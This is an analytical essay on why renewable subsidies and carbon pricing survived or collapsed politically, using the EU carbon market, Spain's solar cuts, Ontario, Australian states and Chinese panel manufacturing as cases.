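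Parliament weakened some parts of the market and protected others. In October it voted by 474 to 82 to give industry more free permits for 2026 to 2030, according to *Free emission allowances for industry 2026–2030* by Votemap, an automated tracker of parliamentary votes. The Commission had also proposed to stop cancelling permits held in the reserve above a limit of 400 million. MLex's *European Parliament environment committee backs expanded carbon market reserve* (2026) reports that Parliament's environment committee voted to keep the cancellations but raise the limit to 650 million.

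On 7 December the committee adopted its position on the main proposal by 54 votes to 31, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back stricter carbon trading rules, split with Commission's vision for 2030* (2026). It wants the cap to fall by 3.8% a year in 2031–2033, 3.7% in 2034–2035, 2.7% in 2036–2038 and 1.7% in 2039–2040. These cuts total 30.3% of the starting amount over ten years, compared with 27% under the Commission's plan. Both totals are well below the cut under existing law, which would reach nearly 40% by 2039 and leave no new permits to issue.

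The committee's version also contains significantly more free permits than the Commission's (EUbusiness, *MEPs want compromise on EU plan for carbon market after 2030*, 2026). The most efficient companies would get 10% more as a reward for acting early. Poorer countries would keep the Modernisation Fund, in most cases until 2040, if they made the goal of climate neutrality by 2050 legally binding. The EU would again be paying reluctant countries to accept a stricter policy, but this time the cap would also fall more slowly.

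Neither plan includes the suspension Italy requested. Defenders of the carbon market have so far kept it in place but have not been able to keep the pace agreed in 2023. The full Parliament was due to vote later in December, and Euronews' *ETS survives key vote but still faces centre-right rebellion* (2026) reports that the centre right still opposed the compromise.

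## Spain's retroactive cuts to solar payments

Germany's feed-in tariff created groups that could defend it in parliament. Spain adopted the same kind of tariff, and in 2008 the country built roughly half of the world's new solar capacity, according to Greentech Media's *Spain's renewable energy odyssey*. Over the next five years, governments of both main parties ended support for new plants and cut the payments promised to existing ones. The solar industry won small concessions but could not stop the changes.

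### How the 2007 tariff set off a rush

Spain had only 148 megawatts of solar power at the end of 2006. A royal decree that took effect in June 2007 raised the tariff paid to plants between 100 kilowatts and 10 megawatts by 82%, from 23 to 41.75 cents per kilowatt-hour. Owners would receive the full rate for 25 years and a lower rate after that. The government wanted investors to earn 5% to 9% a year. The best projects earned 10% to 15%, according to *A Cautionary Tale* (del Río and Mir-Artigues, 2014). The study draws on interviews with 18 officials, investors and other experts.

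The table shows why a fixed payment becomes more generous as panels get cheaper. The tariffs are real, but the other figures are invented, on the assumption that each kilowatt of panels produces 1,500 kilowatt-hours a year for 25 years and costs €60 a year to run.

| Situation | Cost to build | Yearly income after running costs | Annual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tariff | €6,000 | €285 | about 1% |
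| New tariff | €6,000 | €566 | about 8% |
| New tariff, cheaper panels | €4,500 | €566 | about 12% |

Unlike Germany, Spain did not lower its rate for new plants every year, so investors kept the savings as panel prices fell. The strong euro made imported panels even cheaper. Banks sometimes lent small investors the whole cost of a plant, and investors were moving money out of the stagnating housing market. Developers also grouped many small plants into "solar orchards", which had the low costs of a large plant but earned the higher rate meant for small ones.

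The decree set a cap of 371 megawatts, but reaching it did not close the scheme. Once Spain had built 85% of that amount, the government had to give a year's notice before the tariff ended. It announced in September 2007 that Spain had passed the 85% mark, which gave investors until September 2008 to connect plants at the old rate. A solar plant took six to twelve months to build, so developers had time to start and finish new projects. In the last four months, they connected nearly 500 megawatts a month. Spain ended 2008 with 3,398 megawatts, nine times the cap.

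The central government seems not to have understood the scale of the boom until about April 2008. Regional governments licensed and registered the plants, and they had no incentive to report the surge, according to Linares and Labandeira in *Renewable electricity support in Spain*. The regions gained jobs and tax revenue, while electricity customers across the country were liable for the subsidy.

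The net cost of supporting solar power rose from €194 million in 2007 to €2.6 billion in 2009. That year, solar received 56% of Spain's support for renewables and supplied 2.45% of the country's electricity. At the same cost per megawatt, 371 megawatts would have cost less than €300 million a year.

### The tariff deficit

Electricity customers did not immediately pay the full cost of the subsidies. Since the late 1990s, Spanish governments had kept regulated electricity charges low to protect consumers, even when the charges did not cover the system's regulated costs, which included power lines and renewable subsidies. The yearly shortfall, called the tariff deficit, accumulated as debt that future customers would repay. Utilities could sell this debt to investors with a government guarantee.

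The deficit was already large before solar support became a major expense. In 2005 the deficit was €4 billion, while solar support cost €14 million. The accumulated debt was €10.8 billion at the end of 2007 and €29.2 billion, about 3% of Spain's GDP, at the end of 2011. Solar support from 2009 to 2011 came to €7.7 billion, equal to more than half of the debt's growth over those three years.

The debt hid the subsidy from the public. After adjusting for inflation, electricity cost about the same in 2011 as in 1996, and del Río and Mir-Artigues could find no clear public reaction to the solar crisis. Hiding the subsidy postponed the conflict until the financial crisis, when the government was under pressure to reduce its debts. It did not protect the subsidy, although feedback theory's reasoning about visible costs implies that it should have.

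### From new plants to plants already built

The first cuts applied only to new plants. Later ones reduced the income of people who had already invested, as the table shows.

| Date | Change | Plants affected |
|---|---|---|
| September 2008 | Tariff of 32 to 34 cents for 25 years, with a quota of about 500 megawatts for 2009 | New |
| November 2010 | Further tariff cuts of 5% to 45%, depending on the type of plant | New |
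| November 2010 | Payments under the 2007 decree to end after 25 years, soon extended to 28 | Existing |
| December 2010 | Limit on the hours of output that earn the tariff each year | Mostly existing |
| January 2012 | No support for new renewable plants of any kind | New |
| December 2012 | Tax on electricity generation | Both |
| Early 2013 | Smaller yearly increases for inflation | Existing |
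| July 2013 | Tariff replaced by a "reasonable return" | Existing |

The limit on hours reduced income immediately. A plant with fixed panels that opened under the 2007 decree could earn the tariff on only 1,250 hours of full output a year, while the plant in the earlier example produced the equivalent of 1,500. If the other 250 hours earned a market price of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, yearly income per kilowatt before running costs would fall from €626 to €534, or by 15%. Two investors told del Río and Mir-Artigues that some developers lost up to 30%.

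The 2013 reform went further by abolishing the tariff. The government estimated what an efficient plant of each type should have cost to build and run, then topped up market income by enough for that standard plant to earn a set return. Owners who had paid more for panels, or borrowed heavily because they were counting on the old tariff, had to bear the extra cost themselves.

Investors called the changes retroactive because the 2007 decree had limited future tariff revisions to new plants. The government did not reclaim money it had already paid. However, the 1997 electricity law had set "reasonable" profitability as the purpose of the support, and many owners were earning more than the government had intended. Behn, Fauchald and Létourneau-Tremblay compare Spain's cuts with those in Italy and the Czech Republic. Bulgaria also reduced payments to existing plants.

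Most of the job losses came before the retroactive cuts. Employment in Spanish solar power fell from 41,700 in 2008 to 13,900 in 2009, when the only change had been the lower tariff and quota for new plants. By 2012 it was below 10,000. Construction continued for longer, but Spain added only 54 megawatts of solar capacity between the end of 2013 and the end of 2018, according to figures in Duffield (2020), *The politics of renewable power in Spain*. In the summer of 2008, it had built about that much every three or four days.

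### Why the industry could not protect itself

The solar industry was less established than its size suggested. Of its 41,700 jobs in 2008, 26,300 were temporary. Spain made about €650 million worth of solar equipment that year and imported more than €5 billion worth, over half of it from China. Much of the subsidy therefore supported factory workers abroad, who could not vote in Spain.

Spain had more than 51,000 solar installations by the end of 2008, many owned by small investors with little political experience. The industry was also divided. A group of large firms left the main solar association in 2009, and the rival associations did not merge until May 2012, four months after the government stopped supporting new plants. Wind and solar companies, which had once lobbied together, began to propose different solutions.

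The industry's letters to members of parliament helped defeat the limit on hours in the Senate, but the lower house approved the limit in January 2011. Germany's feed-in law had survived a similar test in 1997, with metalworkers and machine builders among its defenders. Spain's solar boom had lasted little more than a year, too short a time to build many such alliances.

However, the short solar boom cannot fully explain the cuts, because the government also cut payments for wind power, which was more established locally. Spain had been building wind farms for well over a decade, and most regions had required developers to open factories in return for licences.

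Wind and solar companies faced strong opponents. Spanish utilities had supported renewables at first, and some owned wind farms. But after 2000 the power industry had also built 26 gigawatts of gas plants, expecting demand to grow. Demand fell in the recession, while renewable output kept rising. The gas plants went from running at about half their capacity in the mid-2000s to less than a fifth by 2011. Spain could export little of the surplus because it had few power lines to other countries. Utilities therefore had a reason to want fewer renewables, as the Research Institute for Sustainability notes in *The Lessons of Failed Energy Policies* (2019). Large industrial customers also turned against the subsidies. They had lost their own protected electricity rates and expected to pay more when the government tackled the deficit.

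The debt crisis made the pressure for cuts harder to resist. The EU and the International Monetary Fund were pressing Spain to reform its electricity sector, and both the Socialists and the conservative People's Party made cuts when in office. But the crisis did not make this outcome inevitable. *Renewable energy policy in times of crisis* compares Spain with Portugal, which had also subsidised renewables heavily and had a centre-right government in 2013. Portugal revised its policy but kept its main goals and support. Guerreiro and Jörgens, who wrote the paper, link the difference to the interests of each country's biggest energy companies.

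Spain's experience also complicates Pierson's idea that large, irreversible investments protect a policy. A solar plant costs little to run once it is built, so its owner will usually keep generating after a subsidy cut. Because owners were already committed, the government could pay them less and still get the electricity. However, the cuts gave lenders less reason to trust the government's next promise.

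### Protection through arbitration

The Energy Charter Treaty, an international agreement on energy investment, let foreign investors take Spain to arbitration over the cuts instead of relying on its courts. Arbitration mattered because Spanish courts rejected virtually all the claims investors brought to them, according to Silván and Manzanedo (2025) in *Investor-State Arbitration 2025*, a guide from the legal publisher Chambers. Spanish owners could not use the treaty against their own government.

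Chambers counts more than 50 claims against Spain, worth over €10 billion in total. Spain won some and lost others. By May 2026 it owed more than €2.3 billion in unpaid awards, including interest and legal costs, according to Euro Weekly News' *Multi-billion euro renewable arbitration claims linked to air navigation revenues in Spain* (2026). That is less than the net cost of solar support in 2009.

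Whether investors can collect their awards depends largely on where they go to court. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that investment arbitration tribunals have no authority over disputes between a member state and investors from other member states, and a Swedish appeal court declared one award against Spain invalid for this reason. The European Commission's *Commission Decision 2025 1235 Arbitration Award to Antin* (2025) treats a €101 million award to Antin, an infrastructure investor, as state aid and orders Spain not to pay Antin or anyone who acquires its claim.

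Courts outside the EU have generally sided with the investors. An Australian court ordered Spain to pay over €469 million under four arbitration awards. In August 2026 a US judge allowed two European investors to begin seizing Spanish assets to collect more than $156 million (Mealey's, *Investor Can Enforce Award Worth More Than $156M Against Spain, Judge Says*, 2026). Other creditors have tried to claim Spain's air navigation revenues.

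This protection comes from law and doesn't require a coalition, so an investment fund can win an award without support from Spanish voters. The award compensates the fund for its losses, but it does not restore the tariff or give anyone a reason to support stricter climate policy. The treaty's protection also proved easy to withdraw for the future. Spain and the EU left the treaty in 2025, although existing awards and pending cases still stand.

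### Solar power returns without the old subsidies

Solar construction recovered once panels became cheap. The price of panels fell by 90% in the decade to 2019, and the best Spanish sites could then produce electricity for as little as €24 per megawatt-hour, well below the market price. In July 2017 the government auctioned support for 3,900 megawatts of solar power. Every winning bidder accepted the largest discount allowed, so the government would owe them money only if market prices fell very low. Other developers built without support and sold their electricity directly to large companies. Solar panels generated about 25 terawatt-hours in 2022, up from 7 in 2018.

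Spain's early subsidy helped make solar panels cheaper. Linares and Labandeira attribute much of the fall in prices to the large markets that Germany and Spain created. But Germany installed about seven times as much solar capacity as Spain from 2008 to 2012, so Spain would probably have had cheap panels even without its own boom.

What remained of the solar lobby also had some success. The government had excluded solar power from its first auction, in 2016, and Duffield thinks the industry's criticism was one reason the next auction was larger and open to all technologies. The other main reason was a binding EU target that required Spain to get 20% of its energy from renewables by 2020.

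The clearest victory was the repeal of what critics called the "sun tax", a charge on electricity that people produced and used themselves. The conservative government proposed the charge in 2013 and adopted it two years later, despite objections from the solar industry and environmentalists. All the opposition parties promised to abolish it, and the Socialists did so within months of taking office in 2018. The solar association UNEF then campaigned for lower fixed charges on electricity bills, which would make rooftop panels more profitable. These gains helped the industry sell more panels but did not limit anyone's emissions.

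On paper, the 2021 climate law committed Spain to cut emissions to at least 23% below their 1990 level by 2030 and to reach climate neutrality by 2050. There is little sign that solar companies were decisive in passing it. The Socialist government had published a draft in February 2019, alongside an energy plan that the EU required. The other main parties had their own proposals, which the Elcano Royal Institute compared in *Policy pathways for Spain's energy transition*. Duffield traces the parties' shared support for renewables to concerns about energy imports, the environment and jobs that predate the solar boom. Cheap solar power made the new targets easier to accept, whether or not the industry lobbied for them.

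## Consumer backlash in Ontario and Australia

In Ontario and Australia, electricity bills rose and opposition parties won elections by promising to lower them. Both places had subsidised renewable energy before they priced carbon, and both scrapped the carbon price within about two years of its start. In Spain, customers barely reacted to the solar boom because governments hid much of its cost in a growing debt.

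### Ontario's tariff and its local factories

Ontario's Liberal Party won the 2003 provincial election on a promise to close the coal plants that supplied around a fifth of the province's electricity. The commitment to regulate came before the subsidies, which were partly a way to keep it. A small feed-in tariff followed in 2006, and the Green Energy Act of 2009 expanded it. Most contracts ran for 20 years. Onshore wind farms earned 13.5 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour, large ground-mounted solar plants 44.3 cents, and small rooftop systems 80.2 cents. The rooftop rate was worth about as much as Germany had paid in 2000, although panels had since become much cheaper.

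The tariff came with a local-content rule. At least 50% of a large wind project and 60% of a solar project had to come from Ontario, according to Resources for the Future's *Canada–Renewable Energy*. The rule was meant to give the province's factory workers a stake in the policy, which imported panels had not given workers in Spain. Recharge's *WTO shoots down Ontario appeal* reports that several manufacturers, including Canadian Solar, opened plants in Ontario as a result.

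Japan and the European Union challenged Ontario's local-equipment rule at the World Trade Organization and won a final ruling in May 2013. Charnovitz and Fischer (2014), in *Canada–Renewable Energy*, explain that the rule illegally discriminated against imported equipment, but the judges never settled whether the feed-in tariff was also a prohibited subsidy. Ontario could keep paying for wind and solar power but could no longer require local equipment, so it dropped the rule. By the 2018 election some of the factories had closed, including a Siemens plant that made turbine blades.

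### Votes near wind turbines

The Green Energy Act also took away municipalities' power to reject wind farms. Dalton McGuinty, then premier, later said that leaving these decisions to local politicians would have driven "a stake through the heart of the FIT program". The change worked as intended. Only one onshore wind project failed between 2006 and 2012, for lack of finance, and by 2011 Ontario had signed contracts for around 5,500 megawatts of wind power.

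In a 2010 poll, 90% of Ontarians supported wind energy in their region. But more than 50 groups formed to oppose it, and 78 municipalities passed non-binding resolutions against turbines. Both of the Liberals' main rivals promised to end the feed-in tariff. In the October 2011 election, the Liberals fell one seat short of a majority, and newspapers blamed the turbines.

*Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy* (Stokes 2015, published in the *American Journal of Political Science* the following year) tests that explanation in the 26 of Ontario's 107 electoral districts where developers had proposed or built large wind farms. Stokes located 2,753 turbines and matched them to 6,186 voting precincts of about 350 voters each. Ontario developers had less reason than most companies to put unpopular facilities where they expected little resistance, a tendency that usually causes serious bias in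 such comparisons. Precincts could not refuse a wind farm, and because the tariff was the same everywhere, developers made the most money on the windiest land they could lease.

Stokes first compared how the Liberal vote share changed between 2003 and 2011 in precincts with and without turbines. Suppose it fell from 42% to 35% in precincts without them and from 42% to 30% in precincts with them. The estimated effect would be a loss of 5 percentage points. This assumes that the vote share would have changed by the same amount in both groups if no turbines had been built. As a check, Stokes used wind strength to predict where developers would propose turbines, then estimated how those proposals changed the vote. That method fails if windy places were turning against the Liberals for some other reason, so Stokes controlled for location and distance from the Great Lakes.

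The two methods produced similar estimates. The provincial Liberals lost roughly 4 to 8 points where a company had proposed a turbine and 7 to 10 points where one was running, and the effect extended to precincts 3 kilometres away. The federal Liberal Party, which had no say over the policy, lost little in the same places. Voters apparently knew that the province was responsible, which was easy to see because it had overridden the municipalities.

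Stokes estimates that the Liberals lost 6,050 votes because of the turbines, an average of about 230 in each of the 26 districts. That is too few to explain most of the 18 seats the party lost, but perhaps enough to decide a close race and therefore whether the party kept its majority. The estimate leaves out any wider rural anger that affected precincts with and without turbines equally. After the election, the government effectively stopped approving new turbines, even though most Ontarians supported wind power.

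### The 2018 election and the end of the carbon market

Despite opposition to wind turbines, the Liberals won back their majority in 2014, mostly in cities and suburbs. In January 2017 they started an emissions trading system, which they linked to California's and Quebec's a year later. Ontario had followed the order that advocates of sequencing recommend, introducing a carbon price eight years after the subsidy.

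In June 2018 the Progressive Conservatives under Doug Ford won a large majority after promising cheaper electricity and petrol. The Liberals, who had governed for 15 years, kept 7 of 124 seats. Within weeks the new government shut down the carbon market and cancelled 758 renewable energy contracts. It said cancelling the contracts would save customers C$790 million, and doing so cost the province C$231 million. The legislature repealed the Green Energy Act that December and restored municipalities' say over wind farms.

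The feed-in tariff had benefited clean technology companies directly but "failed to create strong coalitions of support" (*Self-reinforcing and self-undermining feedbacks in subnational climate policy implementation*, 2020). One likely reason is that most of the people it paid were not at risk of losing that income. The government cancelled early-stage projects but kept tens of thousands of contracts with working wind and solar plants, whose owners received a fixed price whether or not Ontario had a carbon market.

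Ontario's strictest climate policy, the coal phase-out, survived. The last coal plant had closed in 2014, and the Ford government did not try to reopen any. The province had owned the plants, so no private coal company was hoping that a new government would let it reopen them. The phase-out is little evidence in the tariff's favour, however, because nuclear reactors returning to service and new gas plants replaced most of the coal power.

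### How much renewables added to Ontario's bills

Household electricity prices in Ontario rose by about 70% between 2008 and 2016. Renewables were only one cause. The province was also paying for nuclear repairs, new gas plants and work on the grid, and falling demand spread those fixed costs over fewer kilowatt-hours.

By the late 2010s, wind and solar supplied about a tenth of Ontario's electricity and accounted for more than a quarter of the cost of generating it. Generation made up a little over half of a typical household bill, so wind and solar made up perhaps 15%. On a bill that had risen from C$100 to C$170, that is about C$25, or a little over a third of the increase. This rough figure is probably too high, because without wind and solar Ontario would have had to pay for other power. Solar was the worst value, supplying only about 2% of the electricity but costing nearly as much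 in total as wind.

Customers saw one large bill, and the tariff was easy to blame because its rates were public and the turbines it supported were visible from the road. In 2017 the Liberals cut household bills by 25%, partly by borrowing money that customers would repay later, much as Spain had done. They still lost the next election. The Ford government cancelled the unbuilt projects. In 2021 it moved most of the extra cost of the remaining wind and solar contracts from electricity bills to the provincial budget, as Germany did a year later.

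### The solar boom in New South Wales

Australia's states paid for rooftop solar rather than wind farms. The most generous scheme was in New South Wales, the most populous state, which began paying 60 Australian cents per kilowatt-hour in January 2010 and promised to continue for seven years. Most states paid households only for the surplus electricity they sent to the grid (a net tariff), but New South Wales paid for everything the panels produced (a gross tariff). In an example from the Audit Office of New South Wales' *Solar Bonus Scheme* (2011), a small system producing 2,073 kilowatt-hours a year earned A$1,244. A household that used 2,500 kilowatt-hours that year would pay A$660 for its electricity and finish A$584 ahead.

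The state had first announced a 20-year net tariff, then switched to the gross tariff less than two months before the scheme began. Consultants had just warned that the gross version would attract more people and that cheaper panels would push up the cost. The state's Treasury did not see their report until after the decision. The law did not limit the number of participants and required a review only when capacity reached 50 megawatts. Capacity had doubled by the time officials finished the review.

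The consultants' forecast of total payments rose from A$362 million in November 2009 to almost A$4 billion in October 2010. Panel prices had more than halved since mid-2009, and federal subsidies covered part of the purchase. At the end of October 2010, the state cut the rate for new customers from 60 cents to 20 cents, and six months later it stopped taking applications. By then about 161,000 customers had joined, nearly 143,000 of them at the 60-cent rate. The Audit Office eventually estimated the cost at between A$1.05 billion and A$1.75 billion.

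Officials knew the scheme was poorly designed for cutting emissions. The taskforce that planned it expected a national emissions trading system to start in 2011, and advised that rooftop solar would not reduce emissions any further once a national cap was in place. The trading plan then failed in the federal parliament. The solar payments also used up most of the state's Climate Change Fund, which paid for energy efficiency programmes, among other things. Some large generation companies complained that federally subsidised rooftop solar had delayed investment in bigger renewable projects.

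### What solar owners defended

In May 2011 the state's new conservative premier, Barry O'Farrell, announced that payments to existing owners would also fall, from 60 cents to 40. The solar industry had agreed at a summit a week earlier that the scheme should close to newcomers (Eco-Business' *Solar power loses shine*), but it fought the cut for existing owners. Industry groups ran a campaign called Go Solar and argued that the government had overestimated the cost by at least A$232 million, according to pv magazine's *Australia government backtrack pleases solar groups*. About 250 people, many of them solar workers, rallied outside a government member's office in Newcastle (Green Left's *Liberals backflip after solar outrage* (2011)).

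O'Farrell dropped the plan after less than four weeks. In the press release announcing the retreat, the NSW Government's *Solar Bonus Scheme* (2011), he cited complaints from the community and his own backbenchers, and admitted that he did not have the votes in the upper house. The Christian Democrats and the Shooters and Fishers, two small conservative parties, held the decisive votes and refused to change contracts retrospectively (Eco-Business' *Solar industry welcomes NSW govt back down*). Their objection to breaking promises saved solar owners A$471 million, but it gave no reason to expect them to vote for a carbon price.

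Other states had similar fights. In 2013, Western Australia announced a cut to the rate paid to existing solar households, then reversed it after protests that began within hours (Energy Matters' *Barnett Backs Down From Solar Backflip*). Queensland avoided such a fight in 2012 by cutting the rate to 8 cents for new applicants and keeping it at 44 cents for existing ones (Queensland Government's *Changes to Queensland Solar Bonus Scheme Announced*).

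Australia's national carbon price had no comparable defence. Julia Gillard's Labor government introduced it in July 2012, charging about 350 large emitters A$23 a tonne and compensating most households through tax cuts and higher benefits. Gillard had said before the 2010 election that there would be no carbon tax. Tony Abbott, the conservative leader, made the broken promise and the cost of electricity central to his successful 2013 campaign. Electricity prices had risen by about 70% in real terms in the five years before 2013, mainly because companies had spent heavily on the grid. Parliament repealed the carbon price in July 2014.

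More than a million Australian homes had solar panels by then, but their owners had little to gain from a carbon price. At A$23 a tonne, it added about 2 cents to the cost of a kilowatt-hour from Australia's coal-heavy grid. A household on the 60-cent tariff still earned 60 cents per kilowatt-hour, but if it bought 7,500 kilowatt-hours a year, it paid about A$150 more before compensation. Owners on a net tariff saved slightly more on the solar power they used themselves, but most bought more electricity than they used from their panels.

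Abbott's government next turned to the renewable energy target, a national quota for electricity retailers. A review it commissioned recommended closing or shrinking the scheme. In 2015 parliament cut the 2020 target for large plants from 41,000 gigawatt-hours to 33,000. The Clean Energy Council, the industry's main association, had offered 33,500 to end a dispute that had frozen investment. Solar groups had campaigned in marginal seats, and the government did not change the separate subsidy for rooftop systems.

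| Policy | Threat | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New South Wales tariff, existing owners | Cut from 60 to 40 cents, 2011 | Government dropped the cut |
| New South Wales tariff, new owners | Closure, 2011 | Closed, with the industry's agreement |
| Western Australian tariff, existing owners | Cut, 2013 | Government reversed the cut |
| National carbon price | Repeal, 2014 | Repealed |
| Renewable target, large plants | Closure or reduction, 2014–15 | Cut by about a fifth |
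| Renewable target, rooftop solar | Closure or reduction, 2014–15 | Unchanged |

Solar owners were most successful when they opposed proposals to take away payments they were already receiving. Even some politicians who helped to repeal Australia's carbon price protected other support for clean energy. The mining magnate Clive Palmer's party voted for the repeal in the Senate but refused to abolish the public bank that lends to renewable projects.

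### The limits on large emitters in 2026

Australia now regulates its biggest industrial sites through the Safeguard Mechanism, which sets a limit, called a baseline, for each site that emits more than 100,000 tonnes a year. The baseline usually falls by 4.9% a year. A mine with a baseline of 951,000 tonnes that emits a million must hand over 49,000 credits. It can buy them from sites that stayed below their own baselines, or from projects elsewhere in Australia that avoid emissions or store carbon, for example in forests.

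The Clean Energy Regulator's *2024–25 Safeguard Mechanism data insights* counts 208 sites under the mechanism, which together produced 29.9% of Australia's emissions. Abbott's government created the mechanism alongside a fund that paid companies and landowners to cut emissions, and the original limits, called baselines, were very loose. In 2020–21 the baselines added up to 179.8 million tonnes, while the sites emitted 137.1 million. Labor tightened the scheme in 2023 with the Greens' votes, and by 2024–25 the baselines had dropped to 126.2 million tonnes, below actual emissions of 132.8 million. The sites' emissions fell by only 2.3% that year. Sites over their baselines exceeded them by 13.7 million tonnes in total, and their owners covered most of that excess with 10.8 million project credits.

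It is hard to connect this reform to rooftop solar. Cheap panels do little for a gas field or a coal mine, and solar households had no direct stake in the change. As with the EU's carbon market, a stricter rule replaced a weak one. Concern about household electricity bills sank the 2012 carbon price, but this scheme adds little to them because companies pay only for emissions above the baseline and power stations on the main grids have no individual limits.

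The fund may have created a more useful group of supporters than the solar tariffs did. It paid for credits from projects such as regrowing forests, and the sellers now need industrial companies to buy those credits. The Carbon Market Institute, the industry body, asks the government to keep the Safeguard Mechanism stable and to "broaden and deepen" it in its submission, *Priorities for the Australian Government’s 2026-2027 Safeguard Mechanism Review* (2026). The institute's members profit from stricter limits, but also from letting companies buy credits instead of cutting their own emissions. The Point's *The Safeguard Mechanism is a key barrier to Australia’s fossil phaseout* criticises the scheme on climate grounds.

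Investors also want the Safeguard Mechanism tightened. The Investor Group on Climate Change (IGCC, 2026) proposes aligning the yearly decline in baselines with Australia's 2035 emissions target and modestly widening the scheme's coverage. The Productivity Commission's *Safeguard Mechanism review* (2026), a submission from the government's economic advisers, supports wider coverage and a charge on the carbon in imported cement. Aluminium producers are warier, and the Australian Aluminium Council's *AAC Submission to Climate Change Authority’s Annual Progress Advice (inc Safeguard)* (2026) warns that frequent changes discourage investment and that the government has only two years of public data to judge by.

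The government's review is due to report in early 2027. The conservative opposition would abolish the mechanism, which the Liberal Party of Australia calls "a carbon tax on business". The party made much the same argument in 2013. The stricter version of the mechanism has not yet been through a change of government.

### Higher bills and nearby turbines

People who object to their electricity bills and people who object to a wind farm are different groups with different complaints. Everyone gets a bill, but few customers can tell how much of it comes from renewables. The solar scheme in New South Wales was expected to add only about 1% to regulated electricity prices, and most of the price increase in Ontario had other causes. Anger about bills therefore depends heavily on politicians telling customers who is to blame. It also grows slowly, as each year's new contracts add to the costs of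 earlier ones.

People who live near a wind farm know what has changed and who allowed it. In Ontario, they turned against the government as soon as a company proposed a turbine. They are few, but they live in the same districts, so they can threaten particular politicians' re-election. In LSE's *Governments who push popular climate policies can be punished* (2015), Stokes suggests involving residents earlier and, if necessary, sharing a project's revenue with them.

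Addressing one complaint may not help with the other and can make it worse. Cheaper turbines lower bills but are just as visible, and paying the neighbours adds to the cost of electricity. Rooftop solar rarely bothers neighbours, but at Ontario's 2009 rates, electricity from small rooftop systems cost 80.2 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 13.5 cents for onshore wind. Solar payments also divide households into those who receive them and those who only fund them. A South Australian minister gave this as a reason for closing that state's scheme in 2011, telling the Parliament of South Australia's *House of Assembly* (2011) that the government was worried about the cost to people who could not afford panels.

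## Solar manufacturing moves to China

Households and investors in Europe and Australia spent much of their solar subsidy on Chinese panels. A feed-in tariff pays the same for electricity wherever the panels were made, so buyers look for the cheapest. Sequencing can work in two ways, by making clean technology cheaper (the cost effect) and by creating companies that lobby for climate regulation (the interest-group effect). Manufacturing in China can still make the technology cheaper, but Chinese manufacturers can't do much lobbying in Germany.

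### How European demand built Chinese factories

China made about 1% of the world's solar panels in 2001 and 70% in 2019, according to *Quantifying the role of globalized solar photovoltaic supply chains* (2022). Its early manufacturers depended on exports. China had no national feed-in tariff for solar power until 2011, and before then European countries, led by Germany, bought most of the world's panels. Scientists who had trained in foreign solar laboratories founded many of the Chinese firms, and German engineering companies sold them production equipment. The firms added their own skill in mass production. At Trina Solar in 2012, 346 of the 425 research and development staff worked on getting products into large-scale manufacture.

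The Chinese government helped solar manufacturers with cheap loans and tax breaks, and later with a large home market. After 2011 China invested more than $50 billion in new solar factories, ten times as much as Europe, according to the International Energy Agency's *China currently dominates global solar PV supply chains*. European electricity customers therefore paid for the industry's start more than for its later dominance. By 2022 China had over 80% of the world's manufacturing capacity at every stage, from purified silicon to finished panels. Enerdata's *Global solar PV market trends 2026* finds only one non-Chinese company, First Solar of the United States, among the fifteen largest panel suppliers in 2025.

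Prices fell as production grew. The industry roadmap ITRPV (2026) calculates that, between 1976 and 2025, the price of panels dropped by 26% each time the total number ever made doubled. After n doublings,

price = starting price × 0.74ⁿ

so five doublings bring a $1 panel down to about 22 cents. Early purchases count for most. If the world has made 10 gigawatts of panels in total, the next 10 gigawatts are a full doubling and lower the price by 26%. Once the total is 1,000 gigawatts, the same purchase lowers it by less than half of one percent. Germany and Spain bought their panels when the total was still small. The formula describes a pattern and doesn't prove that production alone caused it, since Chinese subsidies and overbuilt factories also pushed prices down. In 2025 panels cost about 9 US cents per watt, slightly more than the year before, according to TaiyangNews' *ITRPV Sees PV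 Shipments Stabilize At 706 GW In 2025*.

*Quantifying the cost savings of global solar photovoltaic supply chains* (Helveston, He and Davidson, 2022) estimates that global supply chains saved solar installers in the United States, Germany and China $67 billion between 2008 and 2020. It projects that panels will cost 20% to 30% more in 2030 if countries insist on making their own.

### The rise and fall of German solar jobs

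*Beschäftigung in den erneuerbaren Energien* (Fingerhut and Wink, 2026), a study for the Bertelsmann Foundation, estimates German solar employment for every year since 2000. The figures cover installation and maintenance as well as manufacturing, and include jobs at suppliers.

| Year | Solar jobs in Germany | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 8,800 | Renewable Energy Sources Act passed |
| 2007 | 54,800 | Factories expanding |
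| 2011 | 156,700 | Peak |
| 2013 | 70,200 | Support cut, cheap imports |
| 2017 | 39,900 | Lowest point |
| 2023 | 107,800 | Second boom, mainly in rooftop solar |
| 2025 | 88,200 | Mass production of panels over |

Chinese competition was only one reason for the collapse after 2011. By then, large Chinese manufacturers could make around 2 gigawatts of panels a year, while the bigger European sites made about 0.5. The Chinese firms were producing far more than the world was buying. In 2012 Germany lost 30,400 solar jobs even though it still installed 7.6 gigawatts, which points to imports and falling prices. But in 2013 it lost another 56,100 jobs as installations dropped to 3.3 gigawatts, after the government had cut support for new solar plants by up to 30%.

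Q-Cells, once the world's leading solar cell maker, became insolvent, and the South Korean company Hanwha bought it in 2012. Solon and Sovello also failed, and Bosch announced in 2013 that it would stop making conventional silicon panels. Many of the lost factory jobs were in eastern Germany, where the replacement jobs were often in logistics or services and on worse terms.

The second boom involved much less manufacturing. Meyer Burger and Solarwatt began making panels in eastern Germany again from 2021, but mass production essentially ended in 2024. Germany installed more solar capacity in both 2024 and 2025 than in 2023, yet employment fell. Installers, maintenance firms and exporters of inverters, which convert a panel's output for the grid, now provide much of the work.

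Job numbers are a poor guide to the industry's political success. Solar employment was near its peak in 2012, when the government cut the payments and decided to stop supporting new plants once Germany had 52 gigawatts of solar power. Parliament abolished that limit in 2020, when the industry had little more than a third of the jobs it had in 2011. A likely reason for the change is that new plants had become much cheaper to support.

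More recently, the local part of the industry has also been in trouble. Most of the insolvencies in 2025 were among installers, but in 2026 they spread to project developers and manufacturers (*Insolvenzreport*, 2026). Ten solar and battery companies with annual sales above €10 million filed for insolvency in the third quarter, according to an analysis by the consultancy Falkensteg (Colliander, *Solkraschen i Tyskland*, 2026). One of the largest was Enerparc, which has about 500 solar parks (Evertiq, *Tysk solparksjätte ansöker om insolvens*, 2026). The home-battery maker sonnen followed in October after years of losses (Janzing, *Solarpionier insolvent*, 2026). In December the administrator of EKD, an installer, said the company would have to stop work (*German solar installer EKD to cease operations after insolvency*, 2026).

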